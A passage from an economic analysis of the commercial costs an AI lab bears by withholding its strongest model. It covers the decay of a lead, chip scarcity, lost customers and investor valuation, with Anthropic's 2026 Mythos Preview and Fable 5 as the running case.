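The premium may not fall in a straight line. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, which suggests that the premium keeps halving and never quite reaches zero. If it halves every *h* months, a delay of *d* months loses 1 − 2^(−*d*/*h*) of the total, so a two-month delay would cost between 11% and 21%. By contrast, if GPT-5's premium had fallen in a straight line to zero in the three months before Gemini 3 Pro overtook it, a two-month delay would have cost 89%. The time rivals need to catch up therefore matters much more than the exact shape of the decline.

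The two kinds of evidence point to different conclusions about Mythos Preview's lead. GPT-5.5 matched it on some published tests within 16 days, which suggests the lead was very short. Yet in June Anthropic could still charge twice the Opus price for Fable 5, so customers evidently thought a Mythos-class model was worth more. This was partly because Anthropic kept improving the model while withholding it. Axios reported that Fable 5 beat OpenAI's and Google's competing models on every benchmark at launch, according to Anthropic's own tests. The improvements did not recover the premium Anthropic missed in April and May, but they made that loss a smaller share of what these models would go on to earn.

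A delay can also keep a model from ever earning back its training cost. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, describes Amodei's argument that each model is like a separate company. In Amodei's simplified example, a model earns twice what it cost to train, and the lab as a whole loses money only because it is already spending much more on the next one. If all those earnings followed the straight line above, a two-month delay would cut them from 200% of the training cost to 89% with a six-month lead, turning a profit into a loss, or to 139% with a twelve-month lead. The loss should not change the lab's decision about a model it has already trained. But a lab that expects to hold back its models has reason to spend less on training the next one, or to ask investors for more money.

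### When rivals need the release in order to catch up

The calculation so far has rivals arriving at month *T* whatever the lab does. But a rival that relies on distillation cannot begin until it can query the model. In the extreme case where every rival works this way, withholding the model until month *d* delays them all by *d* months. The lab still starts with the full premium *m*, which still takes *T* months to fall to zero, so it earns the same *mT*/2, only later. Even at Commey's high discount rate of 0.35 a year, a two-month delay reduces the value of that money by less than 6%.

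The cost is somewhat larger if the lab's next model will replace this one at month *T* regardless of the delay. The delay then cuts off the end of the premium period, when the premium is smallest, and the share lost is (*d*/*T*)². A two-month delay loses 11% with a six-month lead and 3% with a twelve-month lead.

| Months until the premium is gone (*T*) | One-month delay, rivals' clock already running | Two-month delay, rivals' clock already running | Two-month delay, clock starts at release, successor on a fixed date |
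|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 89% | 44% |
| 6 | 31% | 56% | 11% |
| 12 | 16% | 31% | 3% |
| 24 | 8% | 16% | 1% |

Real rivals are somewhere in between. If they gain on the lab at only a fraction *θ* of their usual speed while it holds back, the lab earns *m*(*T* − *θd*)²/(2*T*), provided no successor cuts the period short. At half speed, a two-month delay costs the same as a one-month delay at full speed. With a six-month lead, that is 31% of what the lab would have earned without a delay.

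For the strongest competitors, *θ* is probably close to one. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 far too soon after the Mythos announcement to have built it by copying. *θ* may be closer to zero for labs that distil other companies' models, but a single comparable system from any seller is enough to start pushing the premium down. The premium may not fall to zero, since, as Sevilla and colleagues note, sellers often keep high profits in markets where customers have few alternatives. Still, blocking distillation protects a lab's premium only until a competitor reaches the same level independently.

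### When every chip is already busy

All of this assumes that the lab has spare chips to serve the new model. If it does not, it has to move chips from the old model to the new one.

Imagine that an hour of chip time earns $6 when it serves the current model and would earn $9 serving the withheld one. The lab pays for the chips either way. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, withholding costs $9 an hour. If customers are already queuing for the current model, the lab puts the chips to work on that and loses only $3. In general, a lab with no spare capacity loses

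*C*(*a* − *b*)

where *C* is the amount of chip time that the new model would have taken over, *a* is what an hour of it would have earned, and *b* is what it earns now. Scarcity does not change the percentages in the table. It shrinks the premium *m* to which they apply.

The lost revenue can even be zero. Mythos Preview cost customers five times as much per token as Opus. If each Mythos token also took five times as much chip time, a busy chip earned the same from either model, and withholding Mythos lost Anthropic no revenue. If each token took only three times as much, the chip would have earned 67% more on Mythos. Anthropic has not published the actual ratio of chip time, but its leaked draft suggests that the ratio was high and the loss small. Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Axios that Fable 5 gives customers a "lower overall cost per task", because a better model needs fewer attempts.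 If so, customers might have paid more for an hour of chip time on the better model than they would at its listed price per token.

The loss also depends on how customers pay. According to Sacra, 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. Subscribers on a flat plan pay the same whichever model they use, so offering them a model that is more expensive to run mainly adds cost, unless it attracts new subscribers or leads existing ones to buy bigger plans. Withholding it from them saves chips. Most of the loss comes from usage customers, who pay by the token.

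Anthropic's accounts suggest that its chips were busy that spring. Tully calculates that the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute at the end of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Between the first and second quarters, revenue rose by 144%, while spending on compute rose by only about 64%, from roughly $3.4 billion to $5.6 billion. Customers were complaining of outages, which fits better with a shortage of chips than with a company filling many idle ones. More efficient models, or chips moved from research to customers, could also explain some of the improvement.

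Even in a shortage, a lab can usually rent more chips if it pays enough. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute between July and September, about half of its compute bill for the quarter. The company said such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than chips under multi-year contracts. If a lab can rent enough chips to serve both models, withholding the new one costs it whatever that model would have earned above the rent. This loss is larger than *a* − *b* when the rent is lower than what the old model earns. The scarcity argument is therefore strongest over a few weeks, when no more chips are available at any reasonable price. It weakens as new capacity arrives, and in late May Anthropic listed new agreements with Amazon, Google, Broadcom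 and SpaceX.

### Anthropic's revenue in the spring of 2026

Labs usually announce their sales as run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, typically the latest month's, scaled up to a full year. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, collected most of Anthropic's announcements. The March figure comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and the May figure from Anthropic's funding announcement (2026).

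| Date | Run-rate revenue | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | not announced |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | not announced |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | not announced |
| 6 April 2026 | over $30 billion | announced the next day |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | partners only |

Some observers distrusted these numbers because they came from the company. Willison replied that lying about them to investors would be securities fraud. The prospectus later supported him, reporting revenue of $4.7 billion for the first quarter and $11.6 billion for the second. Four times the second-quarter figure is about $46 billion, close to the run-rate Anthropic had announced midway through that quarter.

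Anthropic's run-rate revenue tripled in three months, from $14 billion to $47 billion, but this does not show that withholding its best model cost it nothing. About half of the rise had happened by 6 April, before customers knew that there was a better model they could not buy. It is also impossible to tell whether growth slowed afterwards. Between February and early April, revenue was doubling about every 48 days. On 28 May, Anthropic said only that it had passed $47 billion "earlier this month". If it did so on 1 May, revenue had been doubling every 39 days since early April. If it did so just before the announcement, revenue had been doubling about every 79 days.

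Later quarters are no better as a test, because too much else was changing, including rivals' models, prices and the supply of chips. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and other reporters noted that revenue growth fell to 47% in the third quarter, when Fable 5 was on sale throughout. Comparing the two quarters alone would imply that Anthropic grew faster with its best model off the market, which is hard to believe.

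The test requires knowing how much revenue Anthropic would have had if it had put Mythos Preview on sale in April, which nobody can observe. The scarcity formula can still give a rough sense of the amounts. If second-quarter revenue was spread evenly, it came to about $8 billion over the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. The table shows the revenue lost over those days if Mythos would have taken over a given share of the chips serving customers and earned a given amount more per chip than the older models. The percentages are illustrative.

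| Share of chips that Mythos would have taken over | Mythos earns 10% more per chip | Mythos earns 50% more per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.08 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 30% | $0.24 billion | $1.2 billion |

Even the largest of these losses, $1.2 billion, would be hard to see in the revenue figures. Without it, second-quarter revenue would have been about $12.8 billion, and growth over the first quarter would have been 170% instead of 144%. The losses would be large relative to Anthropic's operating profit for the quarter, which was $974 million, its first in the six quarters that the original prospectus covered. A loss of $0.4 billion would equal about 40% of that profit, and a loss of $1.2 billion would exceed it. Amodei's remark that withholding Mythos hurt the company commercially is consistent with a loss of any of these sizes.

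The older models also sold well on their own merits. Mythos Preview broadly outperformed the two-month-old Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, but Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.8 before Fable 5. Each new Opus narrowed the gap with Mythos Preview and so reduced the premium that Anthropic gave up by withholding it. A lab with nothing new to sell in the meantime would probably have lost more revenue.

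FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared its forecasts for Anthropic before and after the government suspended Fable 5 in June. It put almost all the damage in the unlikely bad outcomes of its financial forecasts. Its median date for Anthropic's share sale barely moved, but the chance of a sale before late May 2027 fell from about 88% to about 78%. The suspension came three days after launch, when few customers could have built much on the model, and it ended within weeks, so it is weak evidence about a lab that keeps its best model off sale for half a year.

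Some of the loss would also come too late to show up in that quarter's revenue. A company that tried GPT-5.5 in April might have moved only a small project to it at first and shifted the rest of its spending months later. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue would still have included almost all of that company's usual spending.

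## Customers lost to rivals

When a lab withholds its best model, some buyers wait for it and others buy from a rival. Buyers who wait cost the lab little more than the delay, but those who stay with the rival cost it profit long after the model goes on sale. This later loss is *L* in the first section.

The size of *L* depends on how fast customers come back. Suppose that on the day the lab finally releases its model, the spending that has moved to rivals would have brought it *s* dollars of profit a month, and that a share *r* of what is still missing returns each month. The total loss is

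*L* = *s*/*r*

If a lab's monthly revenue is $100 million lower at first and half of the remaining shortfall returns each month, the lab loses $200 million in total. If only a tenth returns each month, it loses $1 billion.

Switching costs are the money, work and risk involved in changing supplier. When they are low, many customers leave the lab, but most soon return. High switching costs keep most customers from leaving, but also make it hard to win back those who do. The lab loses most when it misses customers choosing their first supplier, because they are free to choose any supplier now but will find it costly to switch later.

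Customers also tend to spend more over time, so a lab that loses a small customer may be losing one that would have become large. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Sacra, which means that its customers from a year earlier, including any that had since left, were together spending nine times as much. Revenue is also concentrated. Customers who spent at least $100,000 a year brought in 74% of the total, and the five largest brought in about a quarter, so *L* could depend on a few purchasing decisions.

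### What lets customers leave and what holds them

Most labs' APIs work in similar ways, so a developer can often change models by editing a few lines of code. Services such as OpenRouter pass a customer's requests to whichever lab's model the customer picks. Many companies do not need to switch because they already buy from two labs. Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate card and bill payment company Ramp, found early in 2026 that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year before (*Anthropic's breakout month*). He suggested that different teams may prefer different models, or that firms may be trying out a second supplier before settling on one. By May, 52% of the firms that used either lab used both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026).

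Reserved-capacity contracts make it harder for customers to switch to a rival, as does the work they have already put into one supplier's tools. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists what a customer leaves behind by switching: chat histories, coding agents that engineers have built into their testing and release systems, connections to other software, and prompts and tests tuned to one model's behaviour. Banks, hospitals and public bodies also want a supplier they can hold liable.

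Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, uses OpenRouter's traffic to judge how closely customers are tied to their AI providers. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at an average of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. Customers were evidently paying for something besides capability. But in the six months to July 2026, the share going to closed models from the four leading US labs fell from 62% to 23%. Those labs still handled nearly three times as many tokens as in January, because total traffic grew so fast. OpenRouter serves customers who want to switch between models, so its traffic probably overstates how readily a large company would switch.

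Habit also keeps customers with a provider. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) credited ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users with speeding AI's adoption at work. The market-share figures help show how much this habit protected OpenAI.

### How fast market share has moved

The Ramp AI Index is the most detailed public record of which labs businesses pay. It measures the share of Ramp's US business customers that paid a given AI supplier during a month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the sample at more than 85,000 businesses. A firm with one cheap subscription counts as much as one that spends millions, and the sample leans towards smaller companies. Ramp sells tools for controlling company spending, so it gains from public worry about AI bills, but it has no obvious stake in which lab businesses choose.

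| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | under 8% | about 32% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The first row comes from VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*, the second from Ramp, the third from IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026), a Chinese report on the index, and the last from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

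Anthropic overtook OpenAI within a year despite OpenAI's head start with consumers. Yet OpenAI's share was about the same in April 2026 as a year earlier. Ramp reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier, but on balance Anthropic grew mostly by signing up firms that were new to AI or wanted a second supplier.

A survey by the news site VentureBeat gives a very different ranking (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Of 162 enterprises that named their main platform for running AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), 53 named OpenAI, 39 Google and 18 Anthropic. Among firms that used OpenAI's agent tools, 69% made them their main platform, compared with 38% for Anthropic's. The sample is small, and VentureBeat has an incentive to attract readers, though it doesn't sell a model. The two datasets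 can both be right, because paying for a model is a much smaller commitment than building on it.

A new model can raise a lab's revenue within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, after a delay requested by the US government. By late August, OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). The figures came from unnamed sources. If they are right, the delay seems mainly to have postponed OpenAI's sales.

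### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's experience from July to September 2026 is the best available evidence of what happens when customers dislike the models they mostly use while a rival's models improve. It is not an example of withholding, because Anthropic had its best model on sale that quarter.

Anthropic told investors in October that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). The amended prospectus put the figure at about $17 billion. Growth fell to 47%, from 144% the quarter before, and nearly all of it came early in the quarter (Blodget, 2026, *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*). Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $65 billion in July implies about $5.4 billion for that month. The amended total then implies an average of about $5.8 billion a month for August and September, only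 7% above July. Run-rate revenue had risen by 38% between May and July.

Mowshowitz blamed a rough patch in the practical quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. People disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, he wrote, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Prices made the problem worse. In July, Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, and Ramp's customers spent three and a half times as much on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Opus 4.8 on a broad index of tests run by Artificial Analysis and, by Taboga's figures, cost 8% less to run on those tests. Ramp's customers spent about a third more on Sol than on Fable 5. Customers who would not pay for Fable 5 were in much the same position as if Anthropic had withheld its best model.

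#### Other explanations

Demand may simply have dipped for the summer. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use drops sharply at weekends, as their other spending does, so holidays plausibly reduce it too. But Blodget expected any seasonal dip to end in September, and token spending by Ramp's customers showed little sign of recovery even in October, when it rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

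Prices were falling across the industry. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that firms were paying 41% less per token in September than in March. OpenAI cut the prices of its two cheaper GPT-5.6 models by up to 80% in late July, according to 许 in *AI交易裂缝扩大*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The article also reported that total token spending by Ramp's customers barely grew in August and September, although they kept using more tokens. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million. That accounts for little of the slowdown, since adding it back raises the quarter's growth by only about five percentage points.

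Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule probably hurt Fable 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* called the rule a huge adjustment for enterprises. In late November Anthropic relaxed it and let enterprise customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). But the rule covered only Fable and Mythos, so it cannot explain why people disliked Opus.

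Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve more customers. Ramp Economics Lab's *Anthropic beats OpenAI* described frequent outages and usage limits in the spring, and Anthropic was still renting expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. But a company that cannot meet demand has little reason to cut prices, so a chip shortage is unlikely to be the main cause.

The stall in August and September was partly industry-wide, and seasonal effects and falling prices fit it well. Neither explains why OpenAI gained on Anthropic over the summer. Anthropic's everyday models and the price and terms of Fable 5 are better explanations.

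#### What it implies for a lab that sells a weaker model

If Anthropic's revenue had kept growing through August and September as fast as it did from May to July, the company would have earned about $2.3 billion more, or 14% of the quarter's revenue. Weaker models surely account for only part of that gap, because it includes every cause of the slowdown and growth that fast was unlikely to last.

Anthropic did not lose customers on balance. The share of Ramp's businesses paying it rose slightly between July and October, but growth in their spending slowed. When half of a lab's customers also pay its main rival, those customers can move their next project to the rival without closing an account, so most of the loss won't show up in a customer count.

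In the spring, by contrast, Anthropic was withholding its best model and still grew much faster. According to PitchBook, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming on real software, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Customers who could not have Mythos Preview could still buy a model that led on the work they cared about. By July, Anthropic's models at that price had fallen behind. Too much else changed between the two quarters for this to be proof, but it suggests that a lab can withhold its strongest model at little cost as long as the one it sells beats rivals at a similar price. Once a rival overtakes that model, the lab has to release something better or lose new spending to rivals.

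### What a lab fails to learn without users

A lab also collects its customers' conversations, corrections and signs of satisfaction as it serves them, and Taboga argues that a competitor cannot buy or easily reproduce this record. A lab that withholds a model gets such feedback on it only from its own staff and chosen partners.

Customer usage has limited value for training when customers do not let the lab train on their data. Anthropic said it would not train models on the data it keeps from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. Rivals may also recover some of the benefit through distillation, and Taboga considers it an open question how long the advantage lasts.

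Knowing what people will pay for may matter more. Kharazian found that customer-service teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, though engineering still accounted for 72%. A lab that serves those teams can see such a shift in its own traffic and build products for it, while a lab without them has to learn about it from surveys or competitors' announcements. Outside users also find faults that a lab's own testing misses, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5's safeguards.

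A lab that keeps selling an older model still gets most of this information. Kharazian expects customer service to run on cheaper, faster models anyway. But the lab cannot learn which jobs only the withheld model can do, and it could charge the most for those.

### Do switching costs outlast a lead?

PitchBook, which sells research to investors, argued in June that switching costs outlast a lead on benchmarks, which fades within months. Its main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which it credited with 54% of enterprise coding. It argued that companies had built the agent so deeply into their release systems and compliance procedures that they would not switch to a better model elsewhere. If so, a lab could withhold its best model for a long time and keep its customers.

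Harrison Rolfes, the analyst who wrote that note, was more guarded in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. He said Anthropic still had to become so embedded that customers could hardly leave.

The evidence supports PitchBook on one point, that customers rarely close their accounts. OpenAI kept its share of businesses while Anthropic overtook it, and Anthropic kept its own share through a poor quarter. But a lab can keep its accounts and still lose revenue. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the money that Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of those businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Such firms have plenty of engineers who can move work between models, and bills large enough to make it worthwhile. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to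 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, to save several million dollars.

Switching costs therefore protect the work that customers have already built around a lab's models much better than the work they have yet to start. When existing customers increase their spending ninefold in a year, most of next year's revenue comes from work not yet started. A company that builds its customer-service agent on OpenAI's platform while Anthropic withholds a better model has little reason to rebuild it when Anthropic releases that model, because the switching costs now protect OpenAI.

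## Investor confidence and visible leadership

Withholding its best model may also make it more expensive for a lab to raise money, because investors can mistake the missing product for weakness. Most investors cannot inspect a withheld model, so they judge the lab by its releases, benchmark scores, revenue and public demonstrations. If these make the lab look worse than it is, it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. That cost is *K* in the first section.

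Suppose a lab is really worth *V*, investors undervalue it by a fraction *u*, and it raises *I* dollars by selling new shares. The new shareholders get a stake worth more than they paid, and the existing owners lose the difference:

*K* = *I* × *uV* / ((1 − *u*)*V* + *I*)

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. If withholding Mythos Preview had led investors to undervalue the company by 2%, its existing owners would have lost about $1.2 billion. That equals the highest earlier estimate of the revenue Anthropic gave up by withholding the model. If investors had undervalued the company by 10%, the owners would have lost $6.7 billion.

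A lab that is not selling shares loses nothing in this way. *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. *K* therefore matters most when a lab withholds a model just before a funding round.

### Why investors read silence as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a firm with good news will usually reveal it. In a simple example, labs are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and each lab knows its own value and can prove it at no cost. If every lab stayed silent, investors would pay the average, 50, for any of them, so every lab worth more than 50 would rather prove its value. Investors would then know that the silent labs were worth 50 at most, and would pay only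 25 for them. Labs worth between 25 and 50 would then prove their value too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst lab has any reason to stay silent.

When Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, it left the third-quarter revenue blank. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, had just been asking what had happened to demand. *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1* (Marcus, 2026) treated the omission as a clue, like the dog that did nothing in the night in the Sherlock Holmes story. Mowshowitz thought the explanation was innocent, because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and Anthropic could not have prepared full accounts to the required standard in that time. Growth had slowed sharply, as Marcus suspected, but Anthropic was not hiding it, as it had already shown investors the revenue figure.

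### When silence is not bad news

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if proof is expensive. If proving its value costs a lab 20, only labs worth more than 40 will do so, and investors will pay 20, the average value of the rest, for a silent one. Silence is still a bad sign, because the best labs can most easily afford to prove their value.

Dangerous models change this, because the strongest labs may have the most to lose by releasing. Suppose the labs worth more than 80 withhold their models for safety, whatever investors think, while the others can still prove their value for free. The silent labs are then a mixture of the best and the worst, and investors will pay about 43 for any of them. That is less than half the value of a lab worth 90, and more than four times the value of a lab worth 10 that can pass for a cautious one. Any lab can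 call its model too dangerous to release, so the claim alone should not persuade investors.

Investors may also not know whether a lab has anything to reveal. Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that this uncertainty too stops the unravelling, because a silent firm may have no news. If a lab uses a stronger model only internally and nobody outside knows it exists, investors will not punish the lab for its silence, but they will not value the lab more highly for having the model either.

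A lab can also announce in advance that it will hold back products, as Safe Superintelligence did. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September and reportedly another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Investors had not expected an earlier product, so they learned nothing from its absence. They were paying for Sutskever's record. Safe Superintelligence shows that a reputation can fund a research group, but $3 billion is about 2% of what Anthropic had raised by June 2026, so the example does not show that a reputation can pay for the data centres of a lab with millions of customers.

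### Proving ability without selling access

A lab can show how good a model is without selling it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through published scores and software flaws that outsiders confirmed. Google, which according to Taboga owns a stake in Anthropic, was one of the partners with access, so at least one large investor could test the model.

OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the company published the proofs. A proof is hard to find and fairly easy for an expert to check, so it is good evidence of ability. The proofs also give rivals far less to train on than the millions of answers they could collect from a model on sale.

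Investors still can't learn from a proof what they most need to know about a product: how often the model fails, what each attempt costs and whether customers would pay for it. The lab also chooses which successes to publish. The DeepSeek episode suggests that investors look to outsiders for such evidence. The Chinese lab released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outsiders had published analyses and the first usage data.

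A private lab can also show an unreleased model to investors who promise to keep it secret. This becomes much harder once the lab sells shares to the public. In the US, Regulation FD forbids listed companies from giving important information to selected investors unless those investors agree to keep it confidential, in which case they cannot trade on it. A listed lab therefore has to show the model to the whole market or leave most of its shareholders unsure what it can do.

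### Do valuations follow the visible leader?

Shares in Google's parent company lost almost 8% in a day in February 2023, after the company advertised its Bard chatbot. This fall is the usual evidence that investors punish companies for withholding AI models. But investors were reacting to a bad demonstration from a company that had finally announced a chatbot, and they were worried about its search business. By mid-May, after Google had opened Bard to most of the world, the shares were above their price before the advertisement.

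Meta had a similar disappointment in 2025. It released two Llama 4 models in April, and developers complained that they performed worse than Meta's benchmark scores suggested. Meta had also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, while still training it. In May The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta's shares fell more than 2% that day, but by the end of June they were over 40% higher than on the last trading day before Llama 4 came out, helped by a strong recovery in the stock market. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, which did not depend on Llama. The failure still cost Meta money, because in June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI lab.

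These cases show little about how investors would treat a company whose main business is selling models. Anthropic is such a company, and investors valued it three times in 2026 under different conditions. The table compares each valuation with annual sales, using run-rate revenue for the first two dates and four times third-quarter revenue for the last.

| Date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation as a multiple of revenue | Anthropic's strongest model |
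|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 | on general sale |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | over $47 billion | at most 21 | partners only |
| November 2026 | about $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 | on general sale, with safeguards |

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* mentions the restricted Mythos model alongside the news that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up. Futurum Group put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion at the time. Anthropic did not need to have its best model on sale to overtake OpenAI.

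But revenue grew even faster than the valuation. If investors had still paid 27 times revenue in May, Anthropic would have been worth nearly $1.3 trillion. Withholding Mythos Preview could explain part of the shortfall, but probably not much. Investors usually pay a lower multiple as a company grows, and the multiple hardly rose again after Fable 5 went on sale. The evidence is consistent with either no discount for withholding the model or one of several percent, and even a few percent would have cost the owners more than the lost sales did.

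OpenAI's experience in 2025 also suggests that investors care more about growth than about a single launch. Many users were disappointed with GPT-5 in August, but in October investors bought shares from OpenAI's staff at a valuation of $500 billion, up from $300 billion in March.

### What share prices did when DeepSeek and Kimi arrived

Share prices are a more direct test because they move within hours. Taboga compared how they moved when two Chinese labs released strong open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. For each release, he chose a short window around the days when investors seemed to react and measured the change in prices from the close on the first day to the close on the last.

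| Price change | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
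| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |

The overall falls were almost identical, but different companies lost value. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and reported very low training costs. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips, and sold Nvidia shares. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens and used many tokens. Taboga argues that investors saw it as one more supplier at the existing price, so they sold shares in the companies that Moonshot could most easily replace.

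Zhipu was the clearest example, losing more than a third of its value in two days of trading after Kimi K3 overtook its GLM 5.2 as the highest-scoring open-weight model. Alibaba and Tencent also publish strong open-weight models but have large businesses elsewhere, and their shares barely moved. Moonshot was reportedly planning to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, or 100 times its annual revenue.

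Taboga concludes that investors should pay less attention to a model's rank on public leaderboards, which changes every few weeks, and more to the company's other assets, such as its customer relationships, products, data and capacity to serve users. If he is right, a lab with these assets can let a rival top the leaderboard for two months without losing much value.

His data cannot establish this. He calls the evidence descriptive and does not try to separate the effect of the releases from other news. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading can make prices unreliable. The test is also too easy for the American labs, because Kimi K3 took the lead from Zhipu but ranked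 third on a broad index of tests, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Zhipu's case is the best evidence that investors punish a company for losing a visible lead when it has little else to sell. Anthropic falls between Zhipu and Alibaba. It depends on its models for nearly all its revenue, but it also has Claude Code and thousands of large customers.

A few days after the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it. Some commentators guessed that American labs keep finished models in reserve for such moments. Taboga found no public evidence for this. If investors believed it, a withheld model could reassure them, since the lab could release it whenever a rival threatened.

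### What Anthropic told investors about holding back

About 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). They do so partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how likely any risk is.

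Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model for more than a month while it improved its defences against theft of the model's parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth. Directors' duties to the public might also conflict with shareholders' financial interests and reduce the value of the shares.

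On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus also told investors that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Investors who bought shares had therefore been warned that Anthropic must keep up but might sometimes choose not to, so a later delay should surprise them less and cause a smaller fall in the share price.

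Anthropic has already lost business by refusing to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them, and the defence department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The dispute was over how customers could use its models, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of withholding one.

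Investors can also have reasons to want a dangerous model withheld. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders would bear the uninsured part, up to the full value of the company. The owners of a $1 billion start-up can lose at most $1 billion, however much damage it does, but Anthropic's owners could lose more than a thousand times as much. The share of a very large harm that falls on the lab, *χ*, therefore rises with its valuation.

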